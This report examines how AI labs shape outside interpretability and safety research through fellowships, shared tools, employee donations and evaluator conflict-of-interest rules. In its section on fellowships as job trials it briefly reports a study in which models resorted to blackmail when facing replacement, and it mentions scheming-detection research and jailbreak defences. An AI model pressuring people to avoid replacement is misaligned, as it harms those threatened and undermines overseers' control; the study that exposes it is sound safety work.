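In a lab-run fellowship, one company pays the researcher, provides the mentor, proposes projects and may offer a job at the end. No other channel gives a lab so many ways to influence the same person. Anthropic started its program in 2025 and OpenAI followed in September 2026, while Google DeepMind's researchers mentor fellows in programs that other organizations run.

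### From a pilot to more than 200 fellows

Anthropic planned its first cohort of fellows as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, starting in March 2025. Its staff had finished about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year, and the company wanted a regular way to do more. It aimed the pilot mainly at mid-career engineers and scientists moving into AI safety, and hoped every fellow would finish as first or joint first author of a paper. Interpretability was one of the pilot's five research areas.

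According to Anthropic, more than 200 fellows have taken part since then, and the program now lasts four months. It also covers many more subjects outside interpretability than before. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists tracks in AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. Anthropic does not seem to have published how many of these fellows worked on interpretability.

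Over 65% of fellows have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts later joined Anthropic full-time. Anthropic reported higher figures for the first cohort, in which over 80% produced papers and over 40% joined the company. In a posting for the 2026 cohorts, Anthropic wrote instead that over 40% had received an offer, which some may not have accepted.

The lower publication rate may only mean that the newest fellows have had little time to publish. The early hiring rate of 40% represents only four to six fellows from a cohort of 10 to 15. Multiplying 35% by 200 would not give a reliable number of hires, because the 200 may include people still in the program.

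### How a fellow gets a project

The application process includes reference checks, technical tests, interviews and a research discussion. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, compared with 3–10% at other selective full-time programs.

Fellows choose among the ideas that mentors pitch and help shape them. They can turn down any idea, but the project has to fit Anthropic's research priorities. Anthropic uses some results directly in its products. One early fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks, or tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, from only a handful of examples. Anthropic calls this work a key component of the safeguards on some of its models.

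The rules on which models fellows can use also affect what they can study in interpretability. Anthropic announced that everyone in the pilot had to use open models and public APIs. Later fellows still mostly do. To study a model's internals, fellows therefore need an open model such as Google's Gemma, while Anthropic's own team can look inside Claude. Fellows can test whether Anthropic's methods work on other models, but they usually can't check what the company reports about Claude's internals.

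### Employment, ownership and publication

Anthropic told its first cohort of fellows that it would not officially employ them, and it has not publicly named anyone else as their employer. Constellation, which runs a shared workspace for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, manages applications and interviews, and Anthropic describes it only as its recruiting partner. Fellows receive benefits that vary by country. They need their own permission to work in the US, the UK or Canada because Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows.

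Anthropic also does not seem to have published who owns fellows' work, or whether its staff review a paper before a fellow can release it. Each project aims for a public output, and the company has promoted many of them. Licenses give only a small clue to ownership. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) says the viewer for attribution graphs is free to reuse but carries an Anthropic copyright notice. Anthropic's own researchers introduced that viewer, though, so the notice doesn't settle who owns a fellow's work.

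The answers to both questions are presumably in the fellows' contracts. Without seeing those contracts, outsiders can tell that most fellows publish something, but not whether any had to drop or delay a result.

### What one fellow costs

For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing. Over four months, or about 17 weeks, the cost of one fellow is

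17 × $3,850 + 4 × $15,000 = $125,450.

| Program | Length | Stipend | Research budget | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic pilot, 2025 | 6 months | $2,100 a week | $10,000 a month | $115,000 |
| Anthropic, May and July 2026 | 4 months | $3,850 a week | $15,000 a month | $125,000 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | $8,000 a month | $30,000 |

The totals leave out staff and mentors' time, and the housing, meals and travel that MATS provides. Anthropic spends roughly two and a half times as much per fellow per week as MATS does, though counting MATS's housing would reduce the difference. Two hundred places at $115,000 to $125,000 each would cost $23 million to $25 million, a little more than all the cash MATS raised in 2025.

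Anthropic's stipend is still rising. For economics and policy fellows starting in January 2027, it advertised $4,615 a week, equivalent to about $240,000 a year and a fifth more than the 2026 rate. A mid-career engineer can afford to change fields on that, but few universities or nonprofits could match it. Someone who chooses a freer position elsewhere may therefore have to give up a lot of money.

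### How circuit tracing works

The program's best-known interpretability project is an open-source version of Anthropic's method for drawing attribution graphs. In its latest call for applicants, Anthropic credits fellows with introducing the method itself. But in the fellows' paper, *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) attribute the method to a team led by Emmanuel Ameisen at Anthropic and describe their own contribution as an efficient implementation that anyone can use.

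A layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between words, and a component called an MLP transforms the information at each word. The method first replaces the MLPs with transcoders. It then runs the model on one prompt and freezes the attention patterns as they were on that run. This makes the rest of the calculation simple enough that the contribution of an earlier feature *s* to a later feature *t* is a single product:

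A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t).

Here a(s) is how active the earlier feature is, and w(s→t) is how strongly it influences the later one on this prompt. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight toward a feature for saying "Austin" is 0.5, it contributes 2. The software calculates all these contributions, discards the small ones and draws the rest as a graph. People then group similar features and label the groups.

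The final step is to test the labels by changing the features. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) gives an example in which the model must name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, the model appears to go from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When Lin suppressed the "Texas" features, the model answered "Albany", the capital of New York. When he suppressed the "capital" features, it answered "Texas". Adding a "California" feature produced "Sacramento". Lin calls this strong evidence that the graph was on the right track, but not proof.

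Hanna and colleagues explain the method's two main weaknesses. Because it freezes attention, it often misses features that determine which words the model attends to. Transcoders are also imperfect copies, and the graph represents whatever they fail to reproduce as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. If much of an answer depends on error nodes, the graph may leave out the important mechanism.

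### What the fellows released

Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built the library with Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors. Anthropic released it on May 29, 2025, about ten weeks after the first cohort was due to start. Decode Research built the version on its Neuronpedia website, where people can draw graphs without writing code. The first release included worked examples on two small open models, Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b.

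Hanna and colleagues saw a practical reason why so few people studied circuits. Many people used SAEs and transcoders to find features, but the only library for connecting those features required users to build a dataset first, and nobody had used open software of this kind on models above 2 billion parameters. The new library needs a single prompt and works on models of up to 14 billion parameters. It saves memory by loading much of the transcoders from disk only when needed.

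The collaboration soon included Anthropic's competitors. In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Decode Research, EleutherAI and Goodfire published a joint review of circuit tracing on Neuronpedia. Four teams had shared the work of training and comparing eleven types of transcoder, and Lin thought any one team would have taken longer alone. Anthropic fellows supplied transcoders for Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning, so users could draw graphs for that model too.

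Lindsey of Anthropic and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind helped write the review's opening discussion, which compares understanding an AI model to biology. A few months earlier, outsiders had seen the two labs as opponents over SAEs. Researchers who used the shared tools may have been following a common view that both labs' teams had helped form, rather than either lab's preference.

### What outside researchers did with it

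Other researchers extended the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, which accepts images as well as text, in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026). They had to train transcoders for this model themselves, and human experts still worked out the final circuit from each graph.

That manual work is slow, so other projects try to automate it. Birardi and Paulo developed a way to group features that play the same part in a graph. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) goes further by having a language model do the labeling. The test was fairly small, with one model and 15 reference graphs from Hanna's group, and the method ignored where in the prompt each feature was active. Reusing the same graphs makes results easier to compare, but any mistakes in them could also affect later tools.

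*Circuit-Diff* uses edits to individual facts in a model to look for where an attribution graph represents those facts. Its public version supports only Gemma-2-2B, one of the two models in the fellows' first release. Making new graphs with it also requires a particular version of the fellows' library, in a copy that Decode Research maintains.

Some outsiders have worked on the method's weaknesses. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) report in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that a team at Fudan University in Shanghai added a way to trace attention. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* compares graphs made from transcoder features with graphs made from the model's neurons. If neurons worked just as well, researchers could skip training transcoders, which takes a lot of compute.

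### People, tools and the published method

The two fellows spread the method in different ways. Their paper lists Piotrowski's affiliation as Anthropic and Hanna's as the University of Amsterdam. Hanna was still helping to report updates to the library in April 2026, almost a year after its release. He also kept working with his former mentor Ameisen. Birardi and Paulo cite a study by Hanna and Ameisen of whether language models plan rhymes in advance. A model counts as planning only if it represents the rhyming word before writing it and that representation affects what it writes.

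The fellowship probably did little to change Hanna's subject, since he had already planned a doctorate on circuits. The effect on people outside the fellowship could be larger, because most users of a free library never go through Anthropic's selection process. Several of the projects stayed with the Gemma family of models and the tools built around it, which is consistent with convenience driving adoption.

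The same researchers might have traced circuits without the fellows' library. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that EleutherAI wrote an open-source version of the method at about the same time. But EleutherAI was also implementing Anthropic's published method, so publishing the method may have done more to steer people toward attribution graphs than the fellowship did. The fellows may mainly have made the method faster and easier to use.

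The idea also started outside Anthropic. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, described how to follow the most important paths between transcoder features and merge them into one graph. Anthropic and its fellows then built better software for it and brought it to a much bigger audience.

### Fellows' interpretability work in 2026

Fellows have also worked on topics other than attribution graphs. In January 2026, Neuronpedia featured *Assistant Axis*, a project by Lu and colleagues, who were Anthropic fellows. They used a method closer to a probe than to a circuit. They looked for a direction in a model's activations that tracks how closely the model keeps to its usual character as an assistant, and tried to keep the model from drifting away from that character.

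Another group of fellows published a new kind of SAE that June. Two examples reveal little about the program as a whole, but they suggest that its mentors do not all push fellows toward one technique. However, both projects fit questions that Anthropic's own researchers were pursuing.

### OpenAI's Safety Fellowship

OpenAI (2026) announced its fellowship on April 6, 2026, and the first cohort runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Fellows receive a stipend, computing support and a mentor from OpenAI. The announcement did not include the stipend amount. Fellows can work remotely or at Constellation in Berkeley, and OpenAI expects each of them to produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset.

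The priority areas for OpenAI's fellowship include safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, privacy, overseeing AI agents and preventing severe misuse. Interpretability is not listed, although it came second on the list for OpenAI's 2023 grants. The new list includes the words "among others", so an interpretability project may still have been eligible, but applicants who went by the list would have had little reason to propose one.

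OpenAI provides API credits and "other resources as appropriate", but no access to its internal systems. An interpretability researcher would therefore need an open model and money for computing, much as Anthropic's fellows do. The two companies differ more in the research they ask for, since Anthropic lists interpretability as an area and has well-known mentors in it.

The announcement came hours after a *New Yorker* investigation reported that OpenAI had dissolved two safety teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) adds that the company disbanded a third, the Mission Alignment team, in February 2026, and argues that the fellowship keeps safety questions at a distance from the company and doesn't rebuild its internal teams. The timing alone doesn't show why OpenAI started the program. But the closures matter to fellows because a mentor's team could be dissolved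 before the fellows finish their work, as happened to the team behind the 2023 grants. The first cohort is still at work, so it is too early to judge its results.

### Google DeepMind's mentors

Google DeepMind does not seem to have a comparable fellowship. Its joint call with Schmidt Sciences and others for research on interacting AI agents offers grants rather than places with a mentor. The call is worth up to $10 million, according to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026).

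Google DeepMind's researchers take fellows through other organizations' programs. One MATS stream studies how to detect and limit scheming by AI systems, and its possible methods include probes. The mentors prepare the project proposals but don't share them until closer to the start, so applicants see only examples, according to MATS's *Google DeepMind*.

Another route is Astra, a five-month program that Constellation runs in Berkeley. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), an applicant known online as yeedrag described getting into the 2026 program. In one stage, applicants had five hours to form hypotheses about a set topic, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation. David Lindner of Google DeepMind then interviewed yeedrag for half an hour, setting a coding problem and asking about a research proposal in the application. Scott Emmons, another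 mentor, made the offer.

Yeedrag could easily have ended up with a different mentor. Yeedrag applied to seven programs, did tests for Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute within Astra, and also had offers from two other programs. Yeedrag accepted Astra mainly to return to Constellation and work in Berkeley. If many applicants choose this way, their topics depend partly on which mentor takes them. That makes steering more likely than if people applied only to labs whose agendas they already shared.

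Constellation is involved in all three labs' programs. It manages applications for Anthropic, provides a workspace for Anthropic's and OpenAI's fellows, and runs the program through which yeedrag found a Google DeepMind mentor. Sharing a building may expose fellows to ideas from outside their own lab, but researchers with three different sponsors may also hear many of the same opinions about what is worth studying.

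### When a fellowship is also a job trial

Anthropic's program lets in people whom traditional hiring might miss. Applicants don't need a PhD, published papers or machine learning experience, and Anthropic reports successful fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. Without the program, an engineer who wants to study interpretability would often need to find a professor willing to take on a newcomer, or live on savings while learning the field. Many of the fellows' results are free for anyone to use.

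The same program is also a job trial. Anthropic has asked at least some applicants how likely they were to accept an offer, and it tells them that strong performance may show they are a good fit. Someone who wants the job has a reason not to annoy the people who might recommend them.

Suppose a fellow on the circuit-tracing project suspected that attribution graphs were misleading because they leave out so much of attention. Two of the method's developers would have been the fellow's mentors. Four months is also a short time to show that an established method fails, since a convincing negative result has to rule out mistakes by the person testing it. Extending the library would be safer, quicker and more likely to lead to a paper. The fellow might therefore avoid the harder question even if nobody at Anthropic discouraged it.

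Some evidence points to openness. In one project, fellows tested 16 leading models in a simulated company where the models could send emails on their own. Some models from every major developer tested, including Anthropic, resorted to harmful behavior such as blackmail when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. Anthropic publicized this unflattering result and still uses it to attract applicants. Hanna and Piotrowski also described the weaknesses of attribution graphs in their paper.

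Neither case is a very hard test. The blackmail study supports Anthropic's long-standing argument that advanced AI is dangerous, and it embarrassed competitors too. People inside the lab already knew the weaknesses of attribution graphs. A better test would be a fellow's paper concluding that one of Anthropic's main interpretability methods doesn't work, or that the company's safety claims about a particular model are wrong. Such papers seem to be rare or absent, which may be because fellows avoid these questions, agree with their mentors, or lack access to Claude's internals. Detailed public accounts by Anthropic fellows of how they chose their topics also seem to be rare or absent.

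Anthropic could use its own records to test whether wanting a job there affects fellows' choice of topic. If it does, fellows who said they would probably accept an offer should choose projects closer to their mentor's earlier papers than fellows who said they probably wouldn't. But people who already like a lab's research are also more likely to want to work there, so the difference could reflect interests they had before the fellowship. Comparing each fellow's application with the finished project would help separate the two explanations.

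In November 2026, Anthropic extended its fellowship program to senior people with the Anthropic Residency. It pays professors, company founders and experienced engineers at an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000 for six weeks to six months, and doesn't require a background in machine learning. Anthropic argues that the ability to frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing is increasingly important in AI research, and that such people often already have it. However, residents will work on problems outlined by Anthropic's researchers. A physicist who joins will almost certainly change subject, but whether the residency adds new approaches to interpretability depends on how much mentors let residents change the problems.

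## Donations from lab employees, and rules that protect independence

In 2025 Transluce, the nonprofit lab Jacob Steinhardt founded, got 38% of its revenue from people who worked at Anthropic or OpenAI. They gave their own money without conditions, and such donors don't propose projects, assign mentors or ask for progress reports. Donations can still influence which research gets done if donors mostly support work they already like, or if nonprofits avoid upsetting people they hope will give again. Both possibilities matter more after Anthropic's public offering in November 2026, because its staff will soon have far more to give.

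### How shares become research money

Labs pay their staff partly in shares, which are hard to sell while a company is private. In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Anthropic's shares now trade on the stock market, but a lockup prevents most holders from selling for up to 180 days after the offering.

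Employees can usually donate more by giving shares than by selling them first. According to UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire*, donors can deduct the shares' full market value from their income and avoid the tax on the gain. For example, if an employee had shares worth $1 million that cost almost nothing, and the tax on the gain were 30%, selling first would leave about $700,000 to donate instead of $1 million.

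Many donors use a donor-advised fund, an account run by a charity. The donor gives the shares to the charity, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends which nonprofits should receive the money. These funds have no yearly payout requirement, so the money can stay in them for years.

Anthropic also matches its employees' donations with company shares. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the company gives three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each that newer employees pledge. With the higher match, a $1 million gift becomes $4 million, three-quarters of it from the company. Matching therefore makes it harder to distinguish an employee's donation from a lab's.

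### How much money, and for what

| Source | What they have promised | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Shares pledged through a program that about half of the staff have joined | $23 billion |
| Anthropic's match | One or three company shares for each pledged share | $53 billion |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company's shares | $80 billion |
| The seven cofounders | 80% of their own shares | $112 billion |

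The founders' figure uses the offer price of $83 a share. The others are based on a TechCrunch estimate that used a price of about $95. By November 23, two trading days after that estimate, the share price had fallen enough to reduce the combined total of those three figures by $12 billion.

The promises also differ in how firm they are. Anthropic has already transferred the shares to its Public Benefit Fund, but its filing for the offering calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the founders have not decided who will receive the money or when. They could also give away nearly all their shares and keep their say in the company, because a founder who keeps just 2% of the shares they held at the offering can still help decide how the founders' joint 50.1%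 of the votes is cast.

Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, is one of the seven. If his stake is about average for the founders, his pledge is worth around $16 billion, nearly a thousand times what Open Philanthropy awarded through the 2021 call for proposals he helped write.

Nobody seems to have published how much of this money will go to AI safety, let alone interpretability. Much of it may go to other causes. Charities that work on extreme poverty and animal welfare are also preparing for donations, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). But interpretability is a small field, so even a tiny share would change it. One-thousandth of the employees' pledges and the match combined would be $76 million, more than four times the 2021 awards.

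Little of this money can have reached researchers yet, because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Transluce received its 2025 donations before both the $6 billion share sale and the public offering.

### Transluce's revenue

According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of this money was unrestricted, so Transluce could spend it on any part of its work. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves.

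If Anthropic's employees had given nothing, Transluce would have had to raise 47% more (32 ÷ 68) from everyone else to keep the same revenue. If those employees tripled their donations and nothing else changed, their share of its revenue would rise from 32% to 59%.

The policy, which Transluce last updated on November 3, 2026, has rules for several kinds of influence.

| Rule | Risk it reduces | What it leaves |
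|---|---|---|
| No funding that gives a funder editorial control or forbids an area of research | A donor blocks a finding or rules out a topic | Staff may avoid a topic on their own to keep donors happy |
| Yearly disclosure of the share of revenue from AI developers and their employees | Readers don't know how much Transluce relies on them | The number of donors and the size of the largest gift |
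| Disclosure of paid evaluations and of free resources such as computing credits | A developer quietly pays for a favorable result | Transluce may still accept both |
| Recusal of anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in it, from evaluating its systems | Someone judges a product that could make them richer | Past jobs, job offers and shares in a competitor |
| Disclosure of relevant funding with each evaluation | Readers miss a conflict that bears on a particular result | Readers have to decide how much it matters |
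| No equity in AI developers | Transluce gains when a developer's value rises | Its donors may still gain, and have more to give |

The ban on editorial control best protects findings that Transluce has already made. It does less to protect the choice of what to study, since a donor who dislikes the research can stop giving. The policy doesn't limit the share of revenue that may come from one company's employees. Capping that share at 10% would have made Transluce less dependent on them, but if it had found no other donors, it would have lost about a quarter of its 2025 revenue.

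It would help to know how many people gave the 32%. If it all came from one donor, losing that person could cause a crisis, but forty donors with different opinions are unlikely to all be offended at once. Transluce could publish the number of donors and the largest donor's share without naming anyone.

Transluce defines a "developer employee" as someone who worked for a developer at the time of the donation. Someone who left Anthropic in June with a fortune in its shares and donated in July wouldn't count, and neither would an outside investor with a large stake. Transluce doesn't explain how it would classify company shares that Anthropic adds to an employee's gift. If it counted them as the employee's, it could truthfully report no revenue from Anthropic even if most of the money originally came from the company.

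Transluce's recusal policy applies to evaluations meant to give the public confidence in a particular AI system or to hold its developer accountable. Most interpretability research has neither purpose, so someone with Anthropic shares could, for example, help a team choose between SAEs and another method. The policy therefore protects the independence of Transluce's evaluations better than it protects the research agenda from steering.

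Even for evaluations, staff must recuse themselves only from work on the developer they have an interest in. A staff member with Anthropic shares could evaluate an OpenAI model, although they would have to report a potential conflict and Transluce might then add scrutiny or remove them. This could soon happen, because on November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with Transluce and three other outside assessors, whom Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called "credible partners". Transluce will assess OpenAI after a year in which it received five times as much from Anthropic employees as from OpenAI employees.

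### The standard behind the policy

Transluce designed its policy to be consistent with AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators. Under Requirement 2.3 of AEF-1, evaluators must publish and implement a conflict-of-interest policy. Transluce's *Governance* dates the standard to December 2025 and states that Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. It is common in a young profession for an organization to follow rules from a group it leads, but Transluce's compliance would be more reassuring if someone else had set the rules.

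The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) sets out what evaluators need when they work inside AI companies. Under its conditions, frontier labs should not own or govern these evaluators or have other significant business with them, and evaluators should not accept rewards that depend on their findings. Donations from lab employees are compatible with these conditions, provided evaluators disclose and mitigate any conflict of interest.

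Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It is unclear whether a nonprofit that gets a third of its revenue from a company's staff would meet this standard. Transformer reported that Holden Karnofsky, who led work on Anthropic's latest safety policy, has acknowledged the problem, noting that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the kinds of nonprofits that might review the company.

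### What other nonprofits disclose

No other nonprofit that works on interpretability seems to publish percentages like Transluce's. In March 2026 Transformer found no published policy on donations from frontier lab employees at FAR AI, which both does and funds interpretability research, or at two other safety nonprofits, the Center for AI Safety and MIRI. These three may receive more or less of this money than Transluce. Transluce's 38% looks high partly because there are so few figures to compare it with, and publishing such a figure exposes an organization to criticism that others avoid.

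Groups that mainly test models or track AI progress have different rules on funding. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives, and people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It told Transformer that it is usually stricter than this and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. But it uses free model access and tokens from labs, according to its description of its partnerships. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from large labs.

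METR shows that an evaluator can turn down some lab money and survive. A small interpretability group would find this harder, because fewer donors have heard of it and companies need its results less.

### What the largest donors own

Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund most of Coefficient Giving's grants through Good Ventures. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic and a nonvoting observer on its board.

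In early 2025, the couple moved their Anthropic shares, now worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit so they would not personally profit from selling them. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, according to a New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026).

The transfer removes the simplest conflict, that funders might get richer from a grant that helps Anthropic. But the couple's charitable budget may still depend on Anthropic's share price. Anthropic's success would then mean more money for the people who study its models if the unnamed nonprofit pays for AI safety research, but not if it supports only unrelated causes such as malaria nets. Outsiders could check this if the nonprofit were named.

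Public tax records don't settle this. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists total assets of $7.94 billion for 2024, but that figure predates the transfer and doesn't show how much was in AI companies.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers its staff, not its funders. People who investigate grants must list relevant family members, close friends, former employers, mentors and financial interests, and update the list at least yearly. The legal team can ask for an independent reviewer or take someone off a grant. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list. These rules are fairly thorough, but the public summary doesn't mention what the funders own.

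This matters beyond one couple because more of the money for AI safety is likely to come from AI shares. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for outside scrutiny just when it was most needed. This applies only to shares that donors still hold. A donor-advised fund that sells its Anthropic shares early and invests the proceeds broadly would protect its grantees from most of this risk. Founders who plan to give over decades will probably remain exposed for much longer.

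### Bak-Coleman's argument

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the problem extends beyond individual conflicts of interest. His blog post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the connections of the Forum's twelve members to AI companies and charities. Billionaires invest in the companies and fund the charities, the charities help create the evaluators, and staff move among all three. Few of these ties break a rule on their own, but together they make him doubt that the evaluators are independent.

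Bak-Coleman gives the example of Page Hedley, who leads Guidelight, a member of the Forum. Hedley had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked at a university center with funding from effective altruists, directed the AI program at Longview Philanthropy and co-founded a forecasting institute. The effective altruism movement tries to do the most good per dollar and has funded much of AI safety. Bak-Coleman also mentions Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who was a founding advisor to Transluce.

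He judges such ties by a question from METR's own conflict policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. He doubts that people would accept a nonprofit as enough separation between companies and evaluators if the companies were BP and Shell, the charity were "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluators were "Cleaner Futures". He makes the same comparison with tobacco, drugs and nuclear technology.

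The tobacco comparison is weaker than it looks, because Bak-Coleman's example is a foundation that Philip Morris itself funded, whereas Transluce got no money from the labs as companies. A closer comparison is Shell engineers using their savings to pay for independent pipeline inspections. But an early Anthropic employee may have nearly all their wealth in the company, which is much less likely for a Shell engineer. The donation also looks more like the company's when Anthropic adds three shares for each one the employee gives.

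People involved in the Forum responded by sending Bak-Coleman AEF-1. In a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), he argued that the standard has large gaps. He wrote that it doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers, is lenient about family, friends and colleagues, and allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. It also can't stop an evaluator from worrying whether a company will grant access next time.

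He illustrates this with a family of rag dolls. Andy helps found an AI company, gives his shares to his sister Ann and starts an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, Ann offers him a job there at four times his salary.

Transluce's policy would cover some of this. It requires people working on an evaluation to report potential conflicts, and a job offer from the company would surely be one. But recusal is automatic only for interests people hold themselves or through a spouse, partner or dependent, so a sister's shares wouldn't trigger it. The father's charity wouldn't appear in the yearly percentages either, unless he was an employee or the company effectively ran the charity.

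### Unrestricted money, independent donors and the lack of alternatives

Defenders of these donations can point out that unrestricted money, unlike a call for proposals, comes without a list of topics. Transluce's work partly supports this argument. Its tools are quite different from the attribution graphs that Anthropic is known for, which suggests that Anthropic's employees were not donating to promote their own lab's favorite method.

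The reply works less well for the field as a whole, because industrial selection can happen even if every recipient is completely free. Detecting it would require knowing which interpretability groups these donors funded and which they passed over, and donors rarely disclose the latter.

Donors may also disagree with their employers. People who worry most about AI may be the most willing to pay for outside scrutiny of it, including of their own company. Moskovitz is an investor rather than an employee, but he shows that a financial tie doesn't guarantee loyalty. In a statement on the offering, he said, "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing."

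Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organization because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. A funder can have many reasons to turn down a group, and its chief executive, Alexander Berger, rejects the idea that Coefficient is Anthropic's foundation. Still, a lab employee may sincerely want outside scrutiny but prefer the kind that leads to better safeguards over the kind that calls for the company to stop.

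The strongest reply is that there are few other funders. In Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger said that safety organizations such as Redwood Research "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* broadly supports this. It traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that labs publish about their models. The labs did 68% of the evaluations themselves. Funding for the outside evaluations came from a small set of recurring sources and was more concentrated than chance would explain.

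The shortage of other funders explains why a nonprofit accepts the money, but the money can still do harm. If anything, a nonprofit with few alternatives has more reason to avoid offending each donor. Telling Transluce to refuse a third of its revenue would probably reduce the amount of outside research. A more sensible remedy is to add funders with no stake in AI companies, which would reduce the dependence without shrinking the work. Coefficient Giving has asked for more funders to correct its blind spots, but new donors won't help much with that if they just give their money to Coefficient.

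### Public trust and actual bias

Bak-Coleman makes a claim about legitimacy as well as influence. In his first post, he doesn't identify an evaluator that softened or hid a finding, and he writes that his point is about the structure rather than anyone's intentions. His case on legitimacy is strong. If a reasonable person would trust a report less after learning who funded the group behind it, the group has a legitimacy problem even if the report is entirely correct.

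To measure how the funding affects trust, researchers could give two random groups of readers the same Transluce evaluation of an Anthropic model, tell only one group about the 32%, and compare how much each group trusts the evaluation. A third group could be told about the 32% and also read the policy, to show how much of any lost trust its rules restore.

None of this would show whether Transluce is biased. Someone would have to compare its findings with those of evaluators that refuse such money and have tested the same models. If donations affected its judgment, Transluce should be gentler than the others on Anthropic's models, with a smaller gap or none on OpenAI's. No such comparison seems to exist yet, so there is no good evidence either way.

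Bias in the choice of research topics would be harder to see, but researchers could look for it after the lockup ends in spring 2027. Some interpretability groups may then suddenly receive much more money from Anthropic's employees, for reasons largely unrelated to the groups' recent findings. If those groups move toward Anthropic's topics while groups without such donations don't, that would be evidence that the donations steer research. There are few groups, and donors will favor those they already like, so the comparison would have to start from what each group was studying before the money arrived. Groups that want a fair test could publish their research plans now, along with the share of their revenue that comes from lab employees.

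## Whether outside research followed when the labs changed direction

If labs steer outside researchers, those researchers should change direction after the labs do. Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in March 2025 and announced a broader change that December. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. To judge whether outsiders followed, we first need to know whether the labs got them interested in SAEs.

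### Where sparse autoencoders came from

SAEs are a form of dictionary learning, which describes data as combinations of a few patterns from a large collection. In the 1990s, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field used a similar technique to explain how the brain might represent images. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) cite two earlier papers that applied dictionary learning to language. In 2018, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues at Princeton showed that the vector for a word with several meanings, such as "tie", is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for the separate meanings. In 2021, Olshausen and three co-authors, including Facebook's Yann LeCun, used dictionary learning on a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models.

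Anthropic renewed interest in the technique in September 2022 with *Toy Models of Superposition*. Its researchers used small artificial networks to show how a model can store more features than it has neurons, and suggested dictionary learning as one way to recover them. Three months later Lee Sharkey, then at the London startup Conjecture, tried this with Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, using SAEs. They began with artificial data whose features they already knew, and the SAE recovered those features.

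In September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues from Sharkey's MATS stream published a paper that applied SAEs to small open language models. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* came out a few weeks later and reported more than 4,000 features from a layer with only 512 neurons. Anthropic's researchers cited both Sharkey's report and Cunningham's paper. Sharkey had earlier drawn on Anthropic's theory, so ideas were passing in both directions.

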